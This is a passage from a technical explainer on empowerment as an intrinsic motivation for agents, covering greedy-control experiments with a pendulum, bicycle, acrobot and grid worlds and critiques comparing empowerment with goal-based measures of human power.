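3. Average the results for each action, which gives Σ p(s′|a) 𝔈(s′), summed over the next states.
4. Take the action with the highest average, and start again from the state it leads to.

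The capacity-achieving distributions serve only to compute the scores in the second step, and the agent never draws its own actions from them.

Averaging the scores of the possible next states, as in the third step, can give a different result from scoring the averaged next state. If a door leads with equal odds to an ordinary or a swapped two-button room, the average score is 1 bit, but the score of the averaged state is 0. Salge and colleagues note in their 2013 survey that "greedy" therefore needs a more exact definition in noisy worlds, and they regard averaging the scores as the most straightforward choice.

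An agent that always moves to the next state with the highest empowerment may not accumulate the most empowerment over time, or even reach the state where empowerment is highest. This is because empowerment describes only the range of outcomes n steps later. A value function in reinforcement learning adds up the rewards an agent can expect from a state onwards, so always moving to the best next state maximises the total.

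With continuous actions, the agent can't score every action. It may try only a full push in either direction and no push, and miss a better action in between.

### The pendulum

Jung and colleagues simulated a 1-kilogram weight on a 1-metre rod, with a motor at the pivot. The motor produces at most 5 newton-metres of torque, but holding the rod horizontal would take 9.81. From the hanging position, it can raise and hold the rod only up to about 31 degrees. To get higher, it has to swing the rod back and forth to build up energy.

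The agent controlled a pendulum. Every 0.2 seconds it chose among five torques (−5, −2.5, 0, 2.5 and 5) and scored each next state by its three-step empowerment. It knew the equations of motion but had no goal or reward. Starting from the hanging position, it swung the pendulum up without detours and kept it upright for the rest of the 20-second run.

For comparison, Jung and colleagues also controlled the same pendulum with dynamic programming, a standard method that works back from a goal through the whole state space. They set a penalty of 1 for each step away from the upright position, so the method had to find the fastest way up. The two agents moved in nearly the same way, even though the empowerment agent looked only 0.8 seconds ahead, which covered one action plus the three used to compute its empowerment score.

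The upright position has high empowerment because gravity magnifies small pushes there. In the linearised equations without friction, a torque of 1 newton-metre held for 0.6 seconds changes the final angle by about 14 degrees near the top and 8 degrees near the bottom, and the final speed by 1.0 radians per second near the top and 0.3 near the bottom. The same torques therefore lead to more widely separated outcomes at the top. This advantage depends on adding the noise to the outcome, as Jung and colleagues did, rather than to the torques.

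Salge and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 with their faster linear-Gaussian method, and the pendulum again came to rest upright. In *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017), a learned policy with continuous torques also swung the pendulum up reliably. The three studies computed empowerment differently, so the result does not depend on one approximation.

The pendulum's behaviour depends on the step length and power limit. With other settings, Salge and colleagues saw it swing back and forth without end or stay at the bottom, since a high power limit can reverse the empowerment ranking of states. The upright position still had high empowerment in all of their maps.

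### Why the pendulum does not get stuck halfway

Salge and colleagues point out that during the successful swing-up, the pendulum passes through regions of lower empowerment after it has already been in better ones. The agent controls only the acceleration, and a moving pendulum can't keep both its speed and its position, so at some moments even the best action leads to a state with lower empowerment. In this system, these forced drops happen to lead on to states with higher empowerment.

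In a maze where the agent can always stand still, it moves to cells of higher and higher empowerment until no neighbouring cell has more, and then it stays there.

For example, suppose that a corridor five cells long and one cell wide joins a 3-by-3 room to a 5-by-5 room, opening into the middle of the facing walls. An agent using two-step empowerment can reach 10 cells from the middle of the small room, which gives 3.32 bits. It can reach 13 cells from the middle of the large room (3.70 bits), but only 5 from halfway along the corridor (2.32 bits). Going from the middle of the small room to the large one means six moves in a row with lower empowerment than at the start, so a greedy agent never leaves. If the agent instead maximised the sum of its empowerment after each move, crossing would give a higher total than staying, provided it planned at least 18 moves ahead.

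Salge and colleagues leave open which kinds of world allow a greedy agent to find the highest peak in empowerment, but they tentatively suggest that systems which keep moving by themselves are good candidates. Jung and colleagues point to smooth dynamics, where a region of high empowerment also raises empowerment some distance away, so the agent can follow the slope towards it.

### A bicycle and a gymnast

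The second system Jung and colleagues tried was a bicycle moving at 10 kilometres an hour. Its state consists of the frame's tilt, the handlebar's angle and the speeds at which both change. The agent could shift the rider's weight 2 centimetres to either side, turn the handlebar either way or do nothing. The researchers started the bicycle at tilts of up to 10 degrees, combined with tilting speeds of up to 30 degrees a second. The agent kept it upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of these starts, and in many of the failures no action could have prevented the fall.

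The result depended heavily on the definition of falling. Once the bicycle tilted by more than 12 degrees, the simulation froze it for ever, so its empowerment was zero. A real rider can get up again. The experiment shows that greedy control steers away from an irreversible loss of options within its horizon, but the researchers chose to make a fall such a loss.

The third system was the acrobot, two rods that hang like a gymnast from a high bar, with a motor only at the joint between them. The greedy agent, using five-step empowerment, swung it up and balanced it in a handstand, which is a hard control problem. The agent's empowerment did not rise at every step, but it was highest in the handstand.

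We learn less about empowerment from this result than from the pendulum, because one of the agent's three actions had knowledge of the goal built into it. The other two actions were the strongest torque in each direction, which can't balance a handstand because that takes torques in between. So Jung and colleagues added a "balance" action, which follows a formula they had derived for holding a handstand.

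The balance action probably also raised the handstand's score. Far from the handstand, its formula gives a torque larger than the motor can produce, so the action has the same effect as one of the other two. The agent has only two distinct options per step there, which allow at most 32 different five-step sequences, or 5 bits. Near the handstand it has three, which allow up to 243 sequences, or 7.92 bits. Evenly spaced torques, like those used for the pendulum, would have been a fairer test.

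Although the agent had no goal, the look-ahead also reflected Jung and colleagues' judgement about how it should behave, because they chose the shortest one that achieved the desired effect.

### When the agent has to learn the dynamics

Greedy control needs a model of what each action does near the current state. In a further experiment, the pendulum agent started without a model and learned one from its own movements. To make it explore, Jung and colleagues raised the scores of actions whose results the model was uncertain about. An action kept its computed score if the model was certain of the result, and the score rose in proportion to the uncertainty, up to log₂ 125, or 6.97 bits, the highest score possible with 125 sequences.

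The agent reached the upright position after about 250 steps and settled into its final behaviour within three episodes of 500 steps. The comparison algorithm, RMAX, is a reinforcement learner that explores every state it hasn't yet visited. It had the explicit goal of getting upright quickly. It needed 23 episodes with the coarsest of four grids and 165 with the finest, but its final performance was somewhat better than the agent's.

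The speed is not all due to empowerment. The exploration came from the bonus for uncertainty, and the empowerment agent's model generalised from a few observations to nearby states, whereas RMAX had to visit each cell of its grid separately. Jung and colleagues explain that RMAX couldn't use the same kind of model for its costs because the costs are the same nearly everywhere, so the model would have predicted early on that there was no goal to find. An agent that needs no reward has the advantage of avoiding this problem.

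Without an exploration bonus, an empowerment-seeking agent may avoid unfamiliar states. Salge and colleagues point out that when the agent's model of a state is vague, the outcomes of its actions there look noisy, which lowers the state's computed empowerment. The agent can't tell from that value whether the outcomes are random or it just hasn't explored the state.

*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) describes how agents that seek novelty often get distracted by random events they can't control, such as noise on a television screen. Such noise doesn't increase an agent's empowerment, and empowerment is low on slippery ice, where the agent can't determine where it will end up. But agents that seek competence often assume that their model of the world is fixed. An agent that maximises empowerment and already has many options has no reason to learn more, even if it hardly knows its world.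 Salge and colleagues regard empowerment as a complement to curiosity.

### Changing the world instead of moving through it

Greedy control can also lead an agent to alter its surroundings. Suppose an agent stands in the middle of the five-cell corridor, a block fills the cell to its right, and the agent can remove an adjacent block. Its sensor reports only which cell it is in. In two steps it can reach four cells (the fourth by removing the block and stepping into the gap), so its empowerment is 2 bits. Once the block is gone, it can reach all five cells in two steps, which gives 2.32 bits, so an agent under greedy control removes the block. An agent that could climb over blocks would have 2.32 bits either way, so it would have no reason to remove the block.

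*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* studied this on a larger scale, in a three-dimensional world of blocks inspired by the game *Minecraft*. Salge, Glackin and Polani estimated empowerment from a random sample of action sequences, and the agent chose its actions based on these estimates. Agents with different bodies changed the world in recognisably different ways. When the world contained hazards, the agent first secured its own survival and then made more of the world accessible to itself. Because the sampling was random, agents found different ways of dealing with the same challenge.

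The paper compares this to beaver dams and to the stairs and doors people build to fit their bodies. The experiments, which it presents as simple and exploratory, support the modest claim that one rule, with no term for building, produces different structures for different bodies.

### Options that the agent keeps but does not use

Another example from Jung and colleagues is a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid. A passenger waits at one of four stops and wants to go to another. The taxi can move in four directions, pick up the passenger and drop them off. Three-step empowerment is higher than usual at the stop where the passenger is waiting and within two steps of it. Once the passenger is on board, the same is true of the destination. So even without any reward, the agent can find the places a taxi driver needs to go. Jung and colleagues expect a greedy agent to discover them quickly.

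However, the agent would not take the passenger anywhere. Before the pick-up, it can end up in various cells with the passenger either still waiting or on board. After the pick-up, the passenger is on board in every outcome it can reach. It cannot reach a drop-off because even the two closest stops are four moves apart, so the drop-off would be the fifth action. Picking up the passenger therefore lowers the agent's empowerment. A greedy agent can avoid this by trying a drop-off with an empty car, which leaves the state unchanged.

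A longer horizon might remove this obstacle, but it would not give the agent a goal. Jung and colleagues point out that if the task were to hold the pendulum at a slant, the greedy agent would fail even with a motor strong enough to do it. They reply that balancing upright is the most natural task for a pendulum when nobody has specified another. That may be so, but it also means that empowerment looks most successful when the designer's goal is the state with the most options. The cases they studied fit this pattern, since all of them are about staying "alive". Salge and colleagues wrote in 2013 that how to combine empowerment with other goals was a fully open question.

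### Do animals and people behave like this?

The behavioural empowerment hypothesis is that evolution has produced organisms that, when they have no specific goal, act as if they were maximising their empowerment. The weak form concerns only behaviour, which might come from quite different mechanisms. The strong form is that organisms actually compute empowerment. Salge and colleagues mention the strong form but do not propose it for living things, because it would require an explanation of how an animal does the calculation.

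One proposed test of the weak form is to check whether empowerment predicts what organisms do in comparable situations, and whether the states that people prefer have high empowerment. The simulations meet this standard only loosely, because they show only that the formula agrees with human observers' intuitions about which states are sensible, such as an upright pendulum or a central place in a maze.

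There is some evidence that people seek empowerment. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* cites experiments in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and did better when their empowerment was high. The frustration fits this hypothesis, but the better performance is weak evidence for it, because more control makes most tasks easier whether or not people seek it.

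In a much larger study, *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) analysed the choices of 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*, an online game in which players start with four elements and combine them into up to 720 objects. Water and fire make steam, for example, which players can use in further combinations. The researchers compared models of how players choose what to combine next. Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, adopt the empowerment model for their simulated players because it best predicts human choices.

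The quantity in this model is not a channel capacity. As Colas and colleagues restate it, the empowerment of an object is the number of different objects it can help to make, or 0 if the player already has it. The empowerment of a combination is

P(success) × Σ P(object) × (number of objects it can help to make), summed over the possible results.

Like empowerment in a noiseless world, this score rests on a count of distinct outcomes, but there are three differences.

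First, the formula adds up counts instead of logarithms, which makes large but uncertain gains look better. Suppose the sensor shows the product of the latest combination. Combination A has a 50% chance of giving an object that lets the player immediately make 40 new products, and combination B is certain to give one that adds 16.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the game model | 20 | 16 |
| Expected gain in one-step empowerment if the player can already make 10 products | 1.16 bits | 1.38 bits |
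| Expected gain if the player can already make 100 products | 0.24 bits | 0.21 bits |

The game model always prefers A. With a capacity, the better choice depends on how many options the player already has.

Second, the model scores each object by itself. A new object gets its full count even if it only helps to make things the player could already make in other ways, although such an object would add nothing to a channel capacity. It also gets the full count if the player lacks the other ingredients, and the model sets no horizon within which the player must be able to use it.

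Third, the counts come from the game's true list of recipes, which players don't know. They can at best guess that water will be useful in more combinations than, say, cheese. The success probability represents the player's ignorance of the recipes, whereas noise in a channel is a property of the world. *Little Alchemy 2* has no such noise, since the same combination always gives the same result.

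The study is good evidence that people prefer objects with many uses when they explore. It is harder to tell whether they value the options for their own sake, because the goal of the game is to discover new objects, and a player who cared only about that would often choose versatile ingredients too. A test could offer players a versatile object whose uses overlap with those of objects they already have, and a less versatile one that opens up something new. The first would score higher under the game model and the second under channel capacity.

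## Does channel capacity measure control?

An agent that clears a block out of its corridor raises its empowerment, but this counts as gaining control only if channel capacity measures control. Klyubin and colleagues called empowerment a "universal agent-centric measure of control" in the title of one of their 2005 papers, by which they meant potential control.

### The case for potential control

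In everyday use, people control something if they can choose how it turns out and can tell that they did. Channel capacity fits this description well. It is causal, because the table of probabilities comes from setting the actions by hand, so the railway guard does not count as controlling the trains. Actions that all have the same effect add nothing to it, and neither do outcomes that chance decides. It is also 0 if the agent cannot influence what it senses or cannot sense what it influences. The pushable box on the grid added nothing to the capacity until the agent could both push it and sense where it was.

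Taking the maximum over all ways of acting, instead of using the agent's actual behaviour, also matches ordinary judgement. In a football example that *Active Inference* (2026) takes from Polani, a player in front of an open goal has only one option if they want to score, but few people would say the player has lost control of the ball.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies how a person can lose power to an AI that only gives advice, and sets four requirements for measuring that power. The measure should not depend on a guess about which goals are likely. It should track the ability to make outcomes different, rather than the luck of having good ones within reach. It should be zero for an adviser whose messages have no effect. It should also let us calculate by subtraction how much less a person can attain. Oberman rejects empowerment only because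 it fails the last requirement.

### What does a capacity mean for an agent that acts once?

Shannon's theorem describes capacity over many uses of a channel, but an animal running from a predator has only one chance to escape. Even over many steps, the theorem guarantees reliable communication rather than control. The slipping agent's 400-digit message will almost certainly survive a thousand steps, but the agent will still land on the wrong side about 100 times. Coding makes the whole message recoverable despite these errors, but later corrections don't help an agent that needs to be on the left at step seven.

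This objection doesn't apply in a noiseless world with a known starting state. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that capacity in such a world reduces to a count of the outcomes that the agent can tell apart without error. The values for the early grids and mazes are therefore exact for a single attempt.

With noise, capacity still limits what one attempt can achieve. Let the hit rate m(s) of a reading s be the highest probability that any action sequence gives it. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, prove a result for worlds with one step which implies that the hit rates of all readings add up to at least 2 to the power 𝔈. The proof takes two moves. Replacing p(s|aⁿ) by m(s) inside the logarithm of the mutual information can only raise it, and the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average:

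𝔈 ≤ Σ q(s) log₂ [m(s) / q(s)] ≤ log₂ Σ m(s).

Fano's inequality, a standard result that links errors in guessing to information, gives a limit in the other direction. Suppose the agent's target is equally likely to be any of N readings, and that it hits the target with an average probability p. The final reading then reveals at least

log₂ N − H(p) − (1 − p) log₂(N − 1)

bits about the target, as long as p is at least 1/N. This can't exceed the capacity, so a small capacity rules out a high hit rate.

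With two possible readings and a capacity of 0.531 bits, the average hit rate must lie between 72% and 90%. The slipping agent is at the top of this range. Capacity therefore narrows the hit rate on a single attempt only to a range, which can be wide when there are many possible readings.

A stricter measure would count only the outcomes that an agent can bring about for certain. It would score the slipping agent at 0 bits, the same as an agent whose actions do nothing, even though the slipping agent gets the outcome it chose nine times in ten. For a single noisy action, channel capacity is a crude measure of control because it combines the number of outcomes and their reliability into one figure, but it is less crude than a measure that ignores every uncertain outcome.

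### Four sure outcomes against eight uncertain ones

Because empowerment combines the number of outcomes with how reliably the agent can reach them, worlds with the same empowerment can also offer very different chances of reaching a goal. Suppose one agent can choose among four outcomes and always gets the one it picks. Another faces eight outcomes in four pairs, and it can choose the pair, but a coin toss decides which member it gets, so it gets the outcome it wants only half the time. The first agent has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. The second also has 2 bits, since H(S) − H(S|A) = 3 − 1.

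A third agent has eight actions, each aimed at a different one of eight outcomes. It hits its target 86% of the time and otherwise gets one of the other seven at random. Its empowerment is also 2 bits.

| What the agent can do | Hit rate for each outcome | Sum of hit rates | Empowerment, bits | Heitzig and Potham's power, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of four outcomes | 100% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
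| Choose one of four pairs | 50% | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Aim at one of eight outcomes | 86% | 6.85 | 2 | 2.55 |

With 2 bits and eight readings, the average hit rate must be between 50% and about 86%. The two agents with eight outcomes are at opposite ends of this range.

The comparison between four sure outcomes and eight uncertain ones is a weaker objection than it looks. Suppose the agent is equally likely to want any of eight outcomes, and the world with four sure outcomes offers half of them. The agent will then get what it wants half the time in either world, so capacity in bits agrees with average success. An agent that must rely on the result, such as a surgeon or a pilot, would still prefer the four sure outcomes. The third agent is a stronger objection, because it has the same eight possible outcomes as the second and succeeds far more often.

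Heitzig and Potham object that capacity has no clear interpretation as the ability to attain goals, and propose a measure of human power that does. For each goal on a list, they take the probability C that the person would attain it if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. Individual power is then

log₂ Σ C^ζ, summed over all goals,

where the exponent ζ expresses how much reliability matters. They derive this form from a set of axioms, one of which requires that two certain outcomes count for more than two coin tosses. That axiom forces ζ above 1, and they suggest 2. The last column of the table uses ζ = 2, treats each outcome as a goal and leaves out the discount.

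They also compare the two measures directly. If ζ is 1, every outcome is a goal and the person always picks the best action, individual power is at least as high as empowerment. For larger ζ, it is at least as high as a version of empowerment that penalises noise again:

max [I(A;S) − (ζ − 1) H(S|A)], over all distributions p(a).

If ζ is 2, this gives 2 − 1 = 1 bit for the agent that chooses a pair, which matches the table. The eight uncertain outcomes now score below the four certain ones.

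Individual power is a more meaningful measure than empowerment, but it requires a list of possible goals and a model of how the person would pursue each one. Empowerment needs neither, and its inventors saw this as its greatest strength. A designer who doesn't know what the agent will have to do can't write the list, while one who does know has less reason to use empowerment.

### Outcomes that are not worth the same

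Empowerment counts outcomes equally, regardless of their value. A prisoner who can arrange ten books on a shelf, each upright or on its side, has 2¹⁰ possible arrangements, or 10 bits. A free person choosing among four careers has 2 bits if the sensor reports only the career. Salge and colleagues assume that people would rather be free than imprisoned, and use this preference to illustrate what empowerment captures. Empowerment captures the preference only if the description of the world includes the many other things a free person can do.

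Their defence is the condition "everything else being equal", which can be made precise. Suppose that, however the final readings are valued, the agent's best expected value is at least as high in state X as in state Y. The agent can then reproduce in X any distribution of readings that it could produce in Y, if necessary by randomising among its action sequences. Randomising does not increase empowerment, so empowerment in X is at least as high as in Y. An agent that gains options without losing any therefore never gets a lower score, whatever it turns out to want.

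Oberman uses a similar ordering, which compares the whole sets of futures that people can bring about. Measures of power that respect this ordering all agree on the pairs it ranks and disagree only about the rest, such as a person who is wealthy but housebound and one who is poor but mobile. Neither the prisoner nor the free person can do everything the other can, and the same is true of the agent with four sure outcomes and the agent with eight uncertain ones. A comparison that assumes "everything else being equal" doesn't apply to these pairs, because they differ in more than one respect.

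A change in bits can therefore hide a loss. If a patient loses access to the only hospital but gets a television with a hundred channels, their empowerment may rise. Oberman addresses this kind of loss by requiring that a measure let us subtract what a person can attain now from what they could attain before. Meeting that requirement involves considering what the person values, which empowerment leaves out.

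Empowerment ignores how good outcomes are, but this is not always a defect. A person born into a comfortable life that nobody will let them change has good outcomes and little power. A measure that added up the worth of reachable outcomes would confuse the two, and Oberman distinguishes steering from luck to avoid this.

### Influence that the agent cannot perceive

Empowerment counts only the influence that an agent can sense. A patient's control over a neuron adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if only the surgeon notices the neuron firing. This rule makes sense as a guide for the agent's own choices. Salge and colleagues argue that an agent has to sense its influence to reproduce it.

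Empowerment works badly as a measure of an agent's power over others because it counts only effects that reach the agent's own sensors. A worker who opens a valve may poison a river ten kilometres away and never hear of it. The worker's empowerment over the river is 0 bits, even though the poison affects people downstream. It would rise to 1 bit if somebody installed a camera that showed the worker the river, although the valve's effect on the river would be the same.

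Using the state of the world as the channel's output, instead of the agent's sensor, avoids this problem. *Prediction and Empowerment* distinguishes the two quantities as state empowerment and observation empowerment. The difference between them is influence that the agent has but can't sense. However, using the full state creates another problem, because it includes every neuron and speck of dust that the agent can move.

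The flash in the dark is the opposite case, because it raises empowerment but changes nothing that matters to the agent except what it sees. *Prediction and Empowerment* warns that an agent which writes directly to its own sensor learns little about the world, and proposes counting only influence that reaches the sensor through the state of the world. This would exclude altering a camera's memory but not the flash, since light is part of the world. Excluding the flash requires a judgement about what matters.

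### Knowing everything and controlling nothing

Empowerment also depends on perception, because an agent has to know what its actions do. *Active Inference* distinguishes objective empowerment, the capacity of the true channel, from subjective empowerment, the capacity of the channel the agent believes in. It concludes that a better understanding of the environment brings more control. In its model, subjective empowerment increases as the agent explores.

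*Prediction and Empowerment* proves that this can't be a general law. It considers deterministic worlds in which all uncertainty comes from facts that the agent doesn't know, such as the starting state. For any whole numbers m and n of at least 1, it constructs these cases:

| World | What the agent learns about a hidden n-bit number | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sees the number at the start, and its actions do nothing | n bits | 0 bits |
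| The agent never sees the number, but can set a separate m-bit display | 0 bits | m bits |

In the top row, the agent knows everything but controls nothing, while in the other row it can have any amount of control over the display without knowing anything about the hidden number. Since m and n can be any size, an agent can have any amount of knowledge or control without having any of the other.

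If one of an agent's actions always sets a variable to 0, the agent can always predict the variable's final value correctly by taking that action and predicting 0, without learning anything about the original value. Similarly, someone asked whether the light in the next room is on could cut the power and correctly answer that it is off, without learning whether it had been on.

These constructions are deliberately simple, and each proof takes a few lines. They are consistent with the earlier result that knowing the context can't lower an agent's average empowerment. Knowing the context helps an agent use the buttons it has, as in the two-button room, but doesn't make disconnected buttons work.

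The paper also uses the display in a test where the task depends on a hidden 4-bit number. The agent must choose between inspecting that number and setting an irrelevant 8-bit display. An agent that maximises empowerment chooses the display, so it has to guess the number and succeeds in 1 case out of 16. The paper's own method, Bridge-Gap Pursuit, gives no credit for control over a variable that affects neither the task nor what the agent can learn about it, so its agent inspects the number and always succeeds.

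The calculation covers every possibility exactly, so the failure can't be due to bad luck in the search. But the world was designed to produce this failure, and the rival method is given a description of what matters, which empowerment by definition lacks. *Prediction and Empowerment* acknowledges that choosing this description is a normative problem for the task's designer.

The paper also gives a general test of when one objective can stand in for another. The test uses the difference between two scores, each between 0 and 1, for every option. The scores could be empowerment and control over what matters. If an agent picks the best option on one score, its loss on the other is at most the largest difference minus the smallest. If empowerment exceeded control by 0.3 for every option, maximising empowerment would lose no control. If the excess ranged from 0 to 0.5, the loss could be as large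 as 0.5. A small error at the option the agent chooses therefore doesn't show that the loss is small.

### Goals, revelation and capacity

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues examine what lies between empowerment and success at reaching goals. Heitzig co-wrote this paper too. It concerns a robot that wants to help a person without knowing the person's goal, which is one of N candidates. The paper compares three measures:

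- **Empowerment** is the closed-loop capacity from the person's actions to the whole series of states over T steps. The robot's behaviour is part of the channel, so a different robot can change the person's empowerment.
- **Individual power** is Heitzig and Potham's measure, which rises with the probability that the person would attain each goal.
- **Goal revelation** is the mutual information between the person's goal and the series of states. It measures how much an observer who watches events unfold would learn, on average, about which goal the person was pursuing.

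Their main theorem puts these quantities in order:

floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment.

Directed information here is calculated for the person's actual behaviour. It can't exceed empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum over a set of policies that includes that behaviour. Goal revelation can't exceed directed information, because a goal affects the world only through the person's actions.

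The floor uses Fano's inequality again. If people usually attain their goals, an observer who sees a goal attained and guesses that the person wanted it will usually be right, so events must reveal a good deal about the goal. With individual power written as P_ind, the guess is wrong with a probability of at most e = 1 − 2^(P_ind)/N, and the floor is

log₂ N − H(e) − e log₂(N − 1),

or 0 if e is above (N − 1)/N. Suppose there are four goals and the person would attain each with probability 0.9. With ζ = 1, individual power is log₂ 3.6, or 1.85 bits, e is 0.1 and the floor is 1.37 bits. The person's empowerment must therefore be at least 1.37 bits.

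The theorem assumes that everyone sees the full state of the world and that the goal stays fixed for the T steps. Its lower bound also requires that all goals are equally likely, that no sequence of states satisfies two of them, and that none is satisfied at the start. The person need not act optimally, but the probabilities come from a model of how they would act. If the model is wrong, the result applies only to the modelled person.

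High individual power guarantees a certain amount of empowerment, but high empowerment does not guarantee a certain amount of individual power. In the paper's main example, a person stands in a hub with four rooms around it and has three steps to reach the one they want. The hub also has seven switches that don't matter to any of the four goals. One robot blocks the doors and lets the switches work, while another freezes the switches and lets the person through the doors. A third robot could open the doors but rewire the controls so that each control leads to a wrong room.

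| What the robot does | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets only the switches work | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Lets only the doors work | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 1 |
| Opens the doors but rewires the controls | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 0 |

With the switches, the person has eight distinct options at each step, including doing nothing, which gives 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits over three steps. With the doors, they can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps or stay in the hub, which gives 13 possibilities, or log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the switches and lock every door. Adding more switches or steps can make the gap arbitrarily large.

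The result also holds when only the final state counts as the output, as in the original definition. Three steps are enough to reach 64 settings of the switches, or 6 bits, compared with five possible positions for the person, or 2.32 bits.

Goal revelation also fails as a measure of control when the controls are rewired. An observer who knows about the rewiring can still infer which room the person wanted from the one they entered, so revelation stays at 2 bits even though the person never reaches the room they wanted. In the paper's example with two goals, a working interface achieves the chosen goal with probability 0.9, and otherwise produces the same failure whichever goal was chosen. Swapping the two controls leaves revelation at 0.9 bits but lowers the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.

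That argument depends on the person's behaviour staying the same. Someone who noticed the swap could press the other button, just as an agent that always slips can aim for the opposite side. If control means what the person could do after learning the interface, then the two interfaces should have equal empowerment, as they do. But empowerment doesn't measure how hard an interface is to learn, which matters a great deal to its users.

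The locked doors are a more serious failure, because learning would not help. Having the sensor report only the person's location would fix it, giving 0 bits with the switches and 2.32 bits with the doors, but the designer would have to know that rooms matter and switches don't. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that the problem is general, because people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. Human goals are few and coarse, while the number of things an agent could alter grows as the world gets richer and the horizon gets longer.

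The paper divides the gap between empowerment and goal revelation into influence that the person could exercise but doesn't, and influence that comes from randomness in their behaviour, such as exploring, rather than from their goal. The second part is zero for someone who pursues each goal by a fixed plan, so their whole gap is unused capacity. A person with one of N goals never needs more than log₂ N bits, even if more are available.

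Goal revelation can also fall short of log₂ N because different goals lead to the same behaviour, or because different behaviours have results that an observer can't tell apart. If a hundred goals produce only two kinds of behaviour, an observer can learn at most 1 bit about the goal from events.

For goals that overlap, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove another lower bound on goal revelation, and therefore on empowerment, using two quantities estimated from records of people using a system. The first is how often people attain the goal they pursue. The second is the average number of goals that each course of events satisfies, intended or not. Dividing this average by the total number of goals gives the chance of satisfying a goal by accident. The bound is the relative entropy between the success rate and the accidental rate. For example, if there are eight goals, people attain theirs 90%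 of the time, and events satisfy two goals on average, then the accidental rate is 25% and the bound is 1.37 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the bound for monitoring a system but warn against training on it, because rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement.

They also tested how often the three measures agree in worlds not designed to make them fail. They generated 1,000 random one-step worlds of 50 states each, with eight actions and five outcomes, and treated every outcome as a possible goal. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. In 57.8% of the worlds, the state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation.

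This agreement is far better than chance, although the paper calls it close to a coin flip. A random choice among 50 states would agree only 2% of the time, and the state with the highest goal revelation was on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment. In these worlds empowerment is a good, though imperfect, guide to the influence people would use to pursue their goals. Agreement on the ranking of states fell as the worlds got larger, from a rank correlation of 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. Because every outcome was a goal, these worlds had no equivalent of the seven useless switches. According to the paper, adding some could reduce the agreement to zero.
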